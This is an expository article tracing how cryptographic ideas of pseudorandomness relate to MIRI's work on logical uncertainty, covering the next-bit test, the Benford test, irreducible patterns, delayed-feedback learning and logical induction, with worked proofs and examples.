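# Computational pseudorandomness in MIRI's work on logical uncertainty

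## Pseudorandomness and logical uncertainty before 2015

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts, caused by a lack of time to work it out. Someone who knows an algorithm for pi can compute the 87,653rd digit, but they don't know whether it is a 7 until they run the algorithm. Computational pseudorandomness, a notion from cryptography, describes data that look random to anyone with limited computing time, even though a deterministic procedure produced them from very little randomness. From 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of safe artificial intelligence, combined the two ideas. They asked what probability a reasoner with limited time should give to a statement when the truth values of similar statements look random to it.

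Most people would say the probability that digit number 10¹⁰⁰ of pi is a 9 is about 10%. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces the demand that a reasoner assign such a probability back at least to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1967, and attaches the condition that the reasoner has no efficient way to guess distant digits. Under that condition, a reasoner who felt almost sure that the digit was a 9, with no grounds for thinking so, would be reasoning badly.

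Standard probability theory does not allow a reasoner to assign 10% probability to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Let A be "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1, and let B be the claim about the digit. If B is true, then A implies B, because an implication with a true conclusion always holds, so B must also have probability 1. If B is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1, so B has probability 0. The same is true of any other fact that a computation settles. The theory therefore assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

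Garrabrant and colleagues credit I. J. Good with recognising the problem by 1950. A common fix, one form of which the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967, is to require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This removes the contradiction but doesn't determine which probability to assign. Until the reasoner finds a proof, the weakened rule allows a probability of either 10% or 90% for the 7.

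The obvious basis for the 10% is frequency, since about a tenth of the digits computed so far are 7s. But frequency is a good guide only if the reasoner cannot quickly sort the positions into groups where 7s are more or less common. If every twelfth digit were a 7, a reasoner who noticed this and still said 10% at position 1,200 would be making a mistake. The 10% therefore depends on what the reasoner can compute, and cryptographers in the early 1980s had found a precise way to describe this dependence.

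### Randomness relative to an observer

Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, distinguishes three theories of randomness from the second half of the twentieth century. Claude Shannon treated randomness as missing information, described by a probability distribution over the possible values. A digit of pi has only one possible value, so on this view it has no randomness. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin measured the randomness of a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print the digits of pi, so by this measure they are highly structured. Neither theory accounts for assigning a 10% probability to each possible value of an unknown digit of pi. The third theory defines randomness relative to an observer's computing power.

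Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, introduced the third view with a betting game. A player who bets on a fair coin before it is tossed wins half the time. So does a player who bets while it is in the air, although its motion already determines the result. A pocket calculator does not help, because the coin lands before the player can start a calculation. A player with a powerful computer that photographs the coin and works out its speed and momentum might win 51% of the time. The coin is equally deterministic in the last three games, and only the player's resources differ. Similarly, a distant digit of pi is already determined, but someone without the resources to compute it has to guess.

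The formal notion behind pseudorandomness is computational indistinguishability. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali suggested it to define secure encryption. Goldreich credits the later, general formulation to Yao's *Theory and application of trapdoor functions* (1982), which studied the information that a feasible computation can reach.

- An *ensemble* is an infinite sequence of probability distributions X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, where Xₙ produces strings of a length polynomial in n.
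- A *distinguisher* D is an algorithm that reads one string and outputs 1 ("accept") or 0. It may flip coins, and it must finish in polynomial time.
- The *advantage* of D between two ensembles X and Y is |Pr[D(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[D(Yₙ) = 1]|, a function of n.
- An advantage is *negligible* if, for every positive polynomial p, it is below 1/p(n) for all large enough n. Thus 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰ is not.

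Two ensembles are computationally indistinguishable if every distinguisher has negligible advantage in telling them apart. An ensemble is pseudorandom if it is computationally indistinguishable from the uniform ensemble, in which every string of the given length is equally likely. The definitions use negligible advantage as the threshold because if an event has negligible probability in one experiment, the probability that it ever occurs stays negligible when an observer repeats the experiment a polynomial number of times.

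The definition is strong mostly because of the word "every". Goldreich warns that the random number generators in ordinary software have at best passed a particular list of statistical tests, which doesn't guarantee that they will pass another test or suit another application. Permuted congruential generators, a widely used family designed with such tests in mind, illustrate how much weaker that property is. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2026) trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict unseen sequences from small versions of these generators, even when the output was cut down to a single bit.

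### The next-bit test

Blum and Micali used prediction rather than distinguishing. In their next-bit test, a predictor sees the first i bits of a string drawn from the ensemble and guesses bit i + 1. The ensemble passes if no efficient predictor guesses correctly at any position with probability non-negligibly above one half. Their predictors are Boolean circuits of polynomial size, a slightly more powerful model than a single algorithm. The predictor's situation is close to that of a logically uncertain reasoner, who has seen some answers and must assign a probability to the next one.

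Yao proved that an ensemble passes the next-bit test if and only if it passes every efficient statistical test.

One direction of the proof is short. Any predictor can be turned into a distinguisher that runs it on the first i bits and accepts when the prediction matches the next bit. The distinguisher accepts uniformly random strings exactly half the time, and it accepts strings from the ensemble as often as the predictor is right.

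The other direction uses the hybrid argument, a technique from Goldwasser and Micali's work on encryption. Suppose a test D accepts 1,000-bit strings from a distribution X with probability 0.6 and uniformly random ones with probability 0.5, so its advantage is 0.1. For each i from 0 to 1,000, let Hᵢ be the distribution that takes its first i bits from X and the rest from fair coin flips. H₀ is the uniform distribution and H₁₀₀₀ is X. Let aᵢ be the probability that D accepts a string from Hᵢ. Then a₀ = 0.5 and a₁₀₀₀ = 0.6, so the 1,000 differences aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ add up to 0.1, and at least one of them must be 0.0001 or more.

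Fix an i where that happens. Hᵢ₋₁ and Hᵢ differ only at bit i, which is a coin flip in the first and the true bit of X in the second. The predictor therefore works like this:

1. Take the first i − 1 bits of a string from X.
2. Flip a coin to get a provisional value g for bit i, and fill the remaining places with coin flips.
3. Run D on the resulting string. If D accepts, predict g. If D rejects, predict the opposite of g.

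Half the time g is the true bit. The string then has the distribution Hᵢ, and D accepts with probability aᵢ. Let w be the probability that D accepts when g is wrong. Since bit i of Hᵢ₋₁ is right half the time and wrong half the time, aᵢ₋₁ is the average of aᵢ and w, so w = 2aᵢ₋₁ − aᵢ. The prediction is correct if g is right and D accepts, or if g is wrong and D rejects. The probability of this is

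½aᵢ + ½(1 − w) = ½ + (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) ≥ 0.5001.

In general, an advantage of ε on strings of m bits yields a predictor that beats guessing by at least ε/m at some position. Choosing the position i at random gives an average edge of exactly ε/m, so there is no need to know which position it is. Because m is polynomial in n, dividing by it cannot turn a non-negligible advantage into a negligible one. The loss still matters in practice, since the 0.5001 predictor would need about a hundred million predictions before its success rate was two standard deviations above chance.

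### Generators and one-way functions

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient deterministic procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that efficient tests cannot distinguish from a random one. The definition has to limit the tests' running time because the output is statistically far from random. A generator that stretches k bits to 2k bits has at most 2ᵏ possible outputs among 2²ᵏ strings, so a test with unlimited time could list them all, accept only those, and almost never be wrong.

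Blum and Micali built the first generators with a proof of this kind, using the discrete logarithm problem. The function f that raises a fixed number to the power x modulo a large prime is easy to compute, but recovering x from the result appears to be hard. Their generator starts from a secret seed, applies f repeatedly, and computes one bit from each value. It outputs these bits in reverse order, so each new bit comes from a value one step further back in the chain, which an observer could reach only by inverting f. Any efficient method for predicting the next bit better than a coin flip would give an efficient method for computing discrete logarithms.

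A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby, 1999) constructs a generator from an arbitrary one-way function, so the discrete logarithm is not essential. The proof is long, and Goldreich leaves it out of a primer on the subject as too complicated. The converse has a short proof. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits to 2k, and define f(x, y) = G(x) for k-bit strings x and y. If an efficient algorithm could invert f, one could test a 2k-bit string by running the algorithm on it and checking the result. The algorithm would often succeed on outputs of G but almost always fail on random strings, since at most one string in 2ᵏ has an inverse. That test would break G, so f must be one-way. Pseudorandom generators therefore exist if and only if one-way functions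 do.

A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) still described P versus NP as unsettled on 28 November 2026. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough for cryptography, because it would show that some instances of a problem are hard, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to invert on typical ones. Particular candidates can also lose support while the general question remains open. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026)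 discusses a recent example, Anthropic's theoretical attack on structured lattices, which would need a quantum computer far beyond present machines.

### Randomness of a single sequence

All of these definitions apply to distributions and depend on a random seed that the observer does not know, but pi has no seed. If Xₙ is always the first n binary digits of pi, a polynomial-time test can compute those digits and accept only an exact match. Its advantage is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is nearly the maximum possible, so this ensemble is far from pseudorandom by the cryptographic definition.

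An older tradition deals with single infinite sequences. In 1919 the mathematician Richard von Mises proposed basing probability on sequences in which each outcome has a limiting frequency, and this frequency stays the same in every subsequence picked out by an admissible selection rule. A selection rule chooses each position without using the value there, though it may use earlier values. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has the right frequency for a fair coin but fails the second condition, because the rule "take every second place" selects only 1s. Von Mises thought of this condition as the impossibility of a gambling system. The definition also allows frequencies other than one half, such as one tenth.

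The difficulty was deciding which rules to allow. If any mathematical function is allowed, one of them selects exactly the places where a 1 occurs, so no interesting sequence passes the test. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed allowing only rules that a computer could in principle carry out. There are only countably many of these, and a sequence of independent coin flips passes the test for each one with probability 1, so it also passes for all of them with probability 1.

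A sequence can have stable frequencies without being fully random. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that, for any countable set of selection rules, there is a sequence in which the limiting frequency of 1s is one half under every rule, but no initial segment has fewer 1s than 0s. With fair coin flips, the lead would almost surely change infinitely often. A selection rule can detect only a shift in frequency, while a cryptographic test can look for any efficiently detectable regularity, including this one.

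Church's version has a more immediate defect for pi. A selection rule may not look at the next digit, but it may compute that digit from scratch and select the place only if the answer is 7, so that every selected digit is a 7. The same method works on every computable sequence, so the selection rules reintroduce the logical omniscience that caused the trouble with probability.

The remedy is to limit the rules' time, much as the cryptographers limited their distinguishers. The computer scientist Ker-I Ko's 1986 paper *On the Notion of Infinite Pseudorandom Sequences* studied single infinite sequences against tests with bounded time or memory. Under such a bound, a computable sequence can pass, provided that computing it takes longer than the rules are allowed. The ordinary digits of pi still fail against rules allowed time polynomial in n for the nth place, because such rules can compute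 them. The digits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are harder, since the nth is at position 10ⁿ and the standard methods of computing it take time exponential in n. It is a definite mathematical conjecture that 7s make up a tenth of these digits, and of every infinite subsequence that a polynomial-time rule selects. MIRI's first definition, in 2015, would apply the same kind of statement to sentences of logic.

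## The Benford test and irreducible patterns, 2015

Much of the earlier work on probabilities for logical sentences studied what a program's beliefs converge to if it runs forever. In the limit, every provable sentence gets probability 1 and every disprovable one gets 0. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that this only weakly constrains beliefs at any finite time. If the answer to a certain class of questions has been "yes" 25% of the time, a reasoner without time to work out the next answer should give "yes" a probability of about 25%, and a theory that covers only the limit doesn't require this.

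Limits are still useful because they make it possible to prove things about a program without knowing its exact output. Researchers can keep using them by asking the program harder questions as it gets more time. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the first results, gives the example of asking, at time step 2ⁿ, for the probability that the n↑↑↑↑nth digit of pi is a 5, where the arrows stand for an extremely fast-growing function. The probabilities should converge to 1/10. The limit is now taken over a sequence of sentences, and the program has only a bounded time for each one.

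According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, visited MIRI in August 2014 and discussed the probability that a distant digit is 0. Soon afterwards he proposed a project, which he called the Benford test, to MIRIxLA, a local research group.

### The test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) lists the sentences of first-order logic as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. A sentence counts as true if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves it. Given a number N, a program M must output a probability M(N) for φ_N within a time limit that depends on N.

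The test uses the sentences "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The arrow notation starts from 3↑¹k = 3ᵏ. For larger n, 3↑ⁿ1 = 3 and 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1)). The first cases are:

- 3↑¹3 = 3³ = 27, so the sentence is false.
- 3↑²3 = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987, so the sentence is false again.
- 3↑³3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each one the exponent of the three below it. Its first digit is either a 1 or not, but probably nobody will ever know which.

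All these numbers are powers of 3, and powers of 3 obey Benford's law, under which the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For the digit 1 this is log₁₀(2), about 0.301. The law holds because 3ᵉ begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of e·log₁₀(3) is below log₁₀(2), and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as e runs through the whole numbers. *Leading Digits of Mersenne Numbers* (2017) credits Persi Diaconis with using this connection in 1977 to prove the law for a class of sequences that includes the powers of 2 and the factorials. *The Surprising Accuracy of Benford's Law in Mathematics* (2019) reports that 301,029,995 of the first billion powers of 2 begin with a 1, very close to the law's prediction of 301,029,995.66.

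M passes the Benford test if its probabilities for these sentences tend to log₁₀(2) as n grows. The numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are a very sparse subset of the powers of 3, and no one has proved that they follow Benford's law too. The 2016 version of the paper calls this a conjecture and says its truth matters little, since any fast-growing sequence that satisfies the law could replace this one.

A program can pass the Benford test trivially if its author writes the number 0.301 into it. The *generalized* Benford test rules this out by requiring M to find the right probability on every sequence of sentences that looks like flips of a biased coin, whatever the bias. The generalized test therefore needs a definition of when a sequence looks like coin flips.

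### Irreducible patterns

Let T(N) be a time limit and let S be an infinite set of sentence numbers. ZFC must prove or disprove every sentence in S, and some program must be able to recognise members of S within time T(N). Now take any other program W and let it select the members of S that it accepts within time T(N). Write r(m, W) for the fraction of true sentences among the first m that it selects. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every program W and every m ≥ 3 for which W selects at least m sentences,

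|r(m, W) − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m.

- K(W) is the length of W in bits, so longer programs may find larger deviations.
- The factor √(log log m)/√m shrinks to 0, which forces the frequency on every infinite selection to converge to p.
- The constant c leaves room for accidents early in the sequence. It may depend on S but not on W or m.

The rate of shrinking comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which gives the exact size of a coin's long-run fluctuations. The version in MathWorld's *Law of the Iterated Logarithm* implies that the fraction of heads in m flips of a coin with bias p keeps returning to a distance of about √(2p(1 − p) · ln ln m / m) from p, but eventually stays within any slightly wider band. For p = 0.301, this distance is about 0.0097 at 10,000 flips and 0.0011 at a million. If the definition required faster shrinking, a real coin would fail it.

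Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if independent coin flips with bias p decided which sentences in S were provable, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. For a single program W, this follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. Finding one c that works for all programs at once is harder, because among very many programs some will select mostly true sentences by luck. This is why the bound includes K(W). The proof groups programs by length, from 2^ℓ bits up to 2^(ℓ+1). Each group contains at most 4^(2^ℓ) programs, and each program breaks the bound with probability at most ε^(2^ℓ), where a larger c makes ε smaller. The probability that at least one program breaks the bound is therefore at most the sum of (4ε)^(2^ℓ) over all ℓ, which a large enough c brings arbitrarily close to 0.

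The factor K(W) also allows for programs that store the answers. Suppose W contains a list of 1,000 true sentences from S and selects only those, so that r = 1. If the truth values have no shorter description, the list takes well over 1,000 bits, and the bound then allows a deviation of more than 40c. A frequency can't be off by more than 1, so the list can't violate the bound unless c is tiny. Without K(W) in the bound, ever longer lists would give r = 1 at every m, and no constant would be large enough.

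A program that computes the answers, as Church's rules could, can be short, so the factor K(W) does not exclude it. Only the time limit can. Garrabrant and colleagues let T(N) be any increasing function between N and 3↑ᵏN, for some fixed k. The numbers 3↑ⁿ3 eventually outgrow every such function, so a test never has time to write them out. Assuming that the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern therefore amounts to saying there is no shortcut.

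The generalized test also covers sequences with an easy regularity. If the sentences in a set are alternately true and false, the whole set is not an irreducible pattern with probability ½, but the true half and the false half are irreducible patterns with probabilities 1 and 0. M must converge to the right value on each half.

### Comparison with cryptographic pseudorandomness

| | Cryptographic pseudorandomness | Irreducible pattern |
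|---|---|---|
| Object | A distribution for each length, produced from a random seed | One fixed sequence of truth values |
| Test | Reads a string and accepts or rejects it | Reads a sentence's number and selects it or not |
| What must be small | The difference between two acceptance probabilities | The distance between the frequency of truth and p |
| How small | Below 1/q(n) for every positive polynomial q, once n is large | Below c · K(W) · √(log log m)/√m |
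| Target | Uniform random bits | A coin with any fixed bias p |
| Time for tests | Any polynomial | One fixed function T(N) |

The time limits differ more than they appear to in the table, because cryptographers measure time against the length of the input. If the sentences are listed in order of increasing length, N is roughly exponential in the length of φ_N, so even the smallest limit, T(N) = N, allows exponential time by their measure.

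The definition of an irreducible pattern still treats randomness as relative to limited computation, but it covers only frequencies. It is therefore closer to von Mises's selection rules, with a time limit and a rate of convergence added, than to computational indistinguishability. Ville's objection about sequences that lean to one side still applies, because the inequality limits the size of a deviation but not its direction.

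This weakness is an advantage for the 2015 theorem. The generalized test requires M to converge to p on every irreducible pattern, so a looser definition admits more patterns and makes the test harder to pass. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Irreducible Patterns*, one of the forum posts that became the paper, says that the definition only has to be a necessary condition for looking like a coin. Similarly, according to the paper, any reasonable definition based on algorithmic randomness should imply this one.

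An earlier draft, posted in May 2015 as *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty The Benford Test*, was closer to cryptography. It used the numbers n↑ⁿn. When n is a power of 10, so is n↑ⁿn, and its first digit must be 1. The switch to 3↑ⁿ3 removed this exception. The post assumed that no program running in time 2ⁿ could guess all of the first n answers correctly with a probability more than a constant factor above that of a suitably biased coin. Like the next-bit test of Blum and Micali, this assumption is about unpredictability, but it concerns one fixed sequence and a whole run of guesses.

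The published versions don't mention the connection. On randomness, the 2015 report cites Ko's paper on infinite pseudorandom sequences, Per Martin-Löf's 1966 definition of random sequences and a textbook on algorithmic randomness by Downey and Hirschfeldt. The 2016 version keeps Ko and the textbook. Neither version cites Blum and Micali or Yao. Vanessa Kosoy's *Optimal Predictor Schemes Pass a Benford Test* gives a separate translation into the language of complexity theory.

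### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a program that passes the generalized test. It predicts a sentence by looking for a reference class, a simple set of sentences that contains it, and then checking whether some narrower class has a different frequency. On input N it works as follows:

1. Take a candidate probability P from the list 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1.
2. Take two programs of at most log N bits, X and Y, that both accept N within time T(N). X is the reference class and Y is a challenger, which narrows the class.
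3. Go through the sentences that both X and Y accept, in order, and search for a proof or disproof of each for time T(N). Stop at the first sentence that the search does not settle.
4. Let Q be the number of settled sentences and F the fraction of them that are true. Compute the score

   B_N(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ).

5. For each P and Y, keep the lowest score that any X achieves. For each P, keep the highest of these over all Y. Output the P for which this number is lowest.

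A low score means that the reference class is simple and that P fits the observed frequency. The second term, a rearrangement of the inequality in the definition, measures how large c would have to be for the observed frequency F to be compatible with P.

Suppose that a reference class has K(X) = 20, a challenger has K(Y) = 10, the observed frequency is 0.301, and logarithms are natural. The candidate 0.301 scores max(20, 0) = 20. After 10,000 settled sentences, the second term for the candidate 0.5 is 0.199 × 100 / (10 × 1.49), or about 1.3, so 0.5 also scores 20. With X held fixed, the two candidates stay tied until the second term passes 20, which takes about 2.7 million settled sentences. An ordinary statistical test would reject 0.5 after a hundred or so.

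The wait is much longer for the Benford sentences. On any computer that could exist, the search would never get past 3↑³3 and would settle at most two sentences, both false. The theorem describes only the limit, and the 2016 version states that the algorithm's running time is not practically useful.

That running time is of order R(N) = T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N). There are about N candidates, at most about N programs for each of X and Y, and up to N sentences to check, so there are roughly N⁴ simulations, each taking time of order T(N) log T(N). The generalized test allows every predictor this much time but allows the selecting programs only T(N). As a result, if the truth values in some irreducible pattern took longer than T(N) but less than R(N) to compute, a predictor that computed them and gave the correct 0 or 1 every time would fail the test, because its answers would not converge to p.

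### The proof

Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises it. The proof uses a constant C such that a candidate near p always scores below C, while for large N in S every candidate further from p scores at least C.

The proof that a good candidate scores low uses Z as the reference class and sets P to the multiple of 1/N just below p. Any challenger Y then acts as a selecting program on S. The frequency Y finds lies within c · K(Y) · √(log log Q)/√Q of p, by the definition of an irreducible pattern. The score divides by these factors, so the second term stays below a constant that does not depend on Y. Garrabrant and colleagues take C = K(Z) + c.

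A bad candidate P, one at least ε away from p, scores high when Z is the challenger. Any reference class X with K(X) ≥ C scores at least C because of its length. Only finitely many programs X are shorter. Each of these that accepts arbitrarily large members of S selects an infinite subset of S, on which the frequency converges to p. The gap |F − P| therefore stays close to ε or above it, while √Q/√(log log Q) grows without limit as N increases, so the score eventually exceeds C for all of these programs.

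The output therefore lies within ε of p for all large enough N in S. Since this holds for every ε, the output converges to p. If the Benford sentences are an irreducible pattern, as everyone involved assumed, the algorithm also passes the original Benford test.

### A failed attempt

The June 2015 post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a simpler algorithm that the group tried before this one. It was based on Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that favours the shortest programs consistent with the data. The algorithm draws random programs, with short ones more likely, until it finds one that quickly reproduces all the answers known so far. It then uses that program's output for the next question. The group hoped that programs that output "true" with probability 0.301 on Benford sentences would reproduce the known answers more often than other programs.

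The trouble is that this rewards programs for getting all the answers right together. Let A(n) be the fast-growing function n↑ⁿn from the early draft, and consider three sentences:

- a: the first digit of A(n) is a 1.
- b: the first digit of A(A(n)) is a 1.
- t: a and b are both true or both false.

When t comes up, a program does not have time to settle either a or b, and the right probability for t is 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.58. The question about b comes up much later, when there is plenty of time to compute a. If a turns out to be true, t and b have the same truth value, so a program that guesses b differently from t must have got one of them wrong. Programs that repeat their guess do better. If b is in fact true, they get both answers right with probability 0.58, compared with 0.58 × 0.30, or about 0.17, for programs that guess b independently. The surviving programs therefore output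 "true" for b about 58% of the time, when the right figure is 30%.

Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, gives a cleaner example that uses a function whose values look like flips of a coin with bias 1/3. The method's answers on certain inputs alternate between 4/9 and 5/9 when they should converge to 1/3. Neither example comes with a full proof. In the discussion of the June post, Garrabrant conceded that he had none, and that the error might appear in the probabilities for t instead of b. He considered that equally bad because the t sentences also look like coin flips.

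The later algorithm avoids the problem because it compares frequencies within one class at a time, so a guess about t has no effect on its score for b.

### Coherence and undecidable sentences

The algorithm learns frequencies, but its probabilities need not be consistent with the logical relations between sentences. A reasoner should notice that "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" cannot both be true, and give them probabilities that sum to at most 1. The generalized Benford test requires this only in special cases, such as when both sentences belong to irreducible patterns, and then only in the limit.

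The standard requirement is coherence. A coherent assignment gives probability 1 to provable sentences and 0 to disprovable ones, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all φ and ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the algorithm with this standard by looking at the probabilities it assigns to a sentence ψ, then "not not ψ", then "not not not not ψ", and so on. These probabilities tend to 1 if ψ is provable and to 0 if it is disprovable. If ZFC can neither prove nor disprove ψ, it isn't clear that they converge.

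*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Connection to Random Logical Extensions* argues that the two goals do not directly conflict. The Benford test concerns only sentences that ZFC settles, and the remaining part of coherence concerns only those it leaves open. But no program can tell in general which sentences are which, so one can't run a different method on each kind. In April 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* still listed meeting both goals together as an open problem, which logical induction solved later that year.

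One obstacle was the rule that the algorithm stops counting at the first unsettled sentence. The rule prevents a bias that arises when true sentences in some class tend to have short proofs and false ones long disproofs, so that the sentences settled so far are mostly true, whatever the real frequency. *Benford Test with Gaps* reports that every known way of passing the test relied on this rule, and that the rule seemed to interfere with coherence. The post therefore considers sequences that contain undecidable sentences. Suppose a sentence appears to be true with probability p, false with probability q and undecidable otherwise. The natural target is p/(p + q), the share of truths among the decidable sentences, but no algorithm can always reach it.

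The argument takes sentences φₙ that are true, false or undecidable with probability 1/3 each, so that the target is ½. It replaces each φₙ with "φₙ, or M outputs a probability below 3/5 at least n times". There are two possibilities:

- M goes below 3/5 only finitely often. From some point on, the added clause is false, and the new sentences behave like the old ones. M must then converge to ½, which means going below 3/5 infinitely often.
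- M goes below 3/5 infinitely often. The added clause is then true for every n, so every new sentence is true. M must then converge to 1, which means going below 3/5 only finitely often.

Both lead to a contradiction. (The post gives the target in the second case as 2/3, but the argument works with either number.) The post instead proposes a weaker requirement, that M's probabilities approach the interval from p to 1 − q. In the example this interval runs from 1/3 to 2/3, so an algorithm that settled at 0.65 would satisfy the requirement without contradiction. When the post appeared, its author knew of no algorithm that met it in general.

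## Delayed feedback and logical induction, 2016

A reasoner that predicts ever harder sentences must make many new predictions before it learns the answers to old questions. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor studied this delay on its own in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (April 2016). They replaced logical sentences with random outcomes, so that the right probabilities were known in advance.

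### Repeated coins

The paper's main example is a series of fair coins. A forecaster predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and learns how each coin landed only after making all its predictions about it. The loss on each prediction is the squared difference between the predicted probability of heads and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails). The best forecast is always 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 each time. A gambler that always gives heads probability 1 has a loss of 0 on heads and 1 on tails, or 0.5 on average.

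Total loss often favours the gambler all the same. Suppose that the first three coins land tails, the fourth heads and the fifth tails:

| After coin | Predictions so far | Total loss at 0.5 | Total loss of the gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (tails) | 111 | 27.75 | 111 |
| 4 (heads) | 1,111 | 277.75 | 111 |
| 5 (tails) | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 10,111 |

The latest coin always accounts for about nine tenths of the predictions, so a second gambler that always bets on tails is ahead whenever that coin lands tails, and the lead keeps changing. No forecaster can keep its average loss close to that of the better gambler, because it would have to guess every coin correctly. Giving later predictions less weight can even out the coins in this example, but the same weights fail if the coins repeat much more often.

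The fix is to score forecasters only on independent subsequences, in which the feedback on each prediction arrives before the next prediction. Such a subsequence contains at most one prediction per coin. Over 100 coins, the forecaster at 0.5 loses exactly 25, while the gambler loses 1 for every tail, or about 50. The gambler gets ahead only with more than 75 heads, which has a probability below one in a million.

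Garrabrant and colleagues built an algorithm, EvOp, that compares every pair of forecasters in this way, using predictions on which the two disagree. It copies the forecaster whose worst score against any other is best. If some forecaster on its list is optimal on a subsequence, EvOp's predictions there converge to the optimal ones. Convergence is slow because waiting for feedback means discarding nearly all the data. Garrabrant and colleagues give bounds on the time this takes, but write, "To call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement."

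The proof relies on the outcomes being random. To apply it to digits of pi, the authors needed to define what it means for a sequence to look random to forecasters with limited resources. They wrote that they knew of no satisfactory definition, although Garrabrant's group had defined irreducible patterns the year before. *Logical Induction* appeared that September and takes a new approach.

### Prices and traders

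In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. On day n the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ, and it must buy or sell at that price. A share in φ pays 1 if φ is true and 0 if false. The reasoner learns from a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n the program might publish every sentence that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

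A trader is a strategy for buying and selling these shares. For each day n, it writes an order in time polynomial in n, giving the number of shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. Because some sentences remain unsettled, the definition values a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that the published proofs don't yet rule out. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

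Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked about 5 by then. It gains 0.50 every day after that, so it exploits the market.

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) describes the logical induction criterion as a weak form of the "no Dutch book" condition. The classical condition requires that a reasoner never accept a set of bets it is certain to lose, and only a logically omniscient reasoner can meet that requirement. Under the weaker condition, an efficient bookmaker may win some money from the reasoner but cannot win unlimited money at limited risk.

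Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more traders each day and capping each one's losses. It then searches for prices at which the supertrader's orders on day n gain at most 2⁻ⁿ, whatever the truth turns out to be. The supertrader's total gain therefore stays below 1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the supertrader could too, so no trader can.

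Logical induction arguably has an older precursor in defensive forecasting, which chooses each forecast so that a continuous betting strategy cannot gain from it. "Logical Induction" instead credits a 2012 learning algorithm by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, which also used prediction markets, and presents logical induction as an extension of their idea to every sentence of a formal language.

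The criterion also provides the coherence that the 2015 algorithm lacked, because a trader can profit from inconsistent prices without knowing which sentences are true. If φ costs 0.40 and "not φ" costs 0.50, a trader who buys one share of each spends 0.90 and is certain to receive 1.

### Pseudorandomness relative to the reasoner

The new definition of pseudorandomness uses divergent weightings. A divergent weighting is a sequence of numbers w₁, w₂, w₃, … between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. If every weight is 0 or 1, the weighting selects an infinite subsequence, and fractional weights select some members only partly. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be sentences that the axioms either prove or disprove, and let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is provable and 0 otherwise. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p over a set of divergent weightings if, for every weighting in the set,

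(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p as n → ∞.

The theorem applies to weightings that a polynomial-time program can output as continuous formulas in a logical inductor's own prices. If a polynomial-time program can also output the sequence φₙ, and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p over all these weightings, then the inductor's price Pₙ(φₙ) converges to p.

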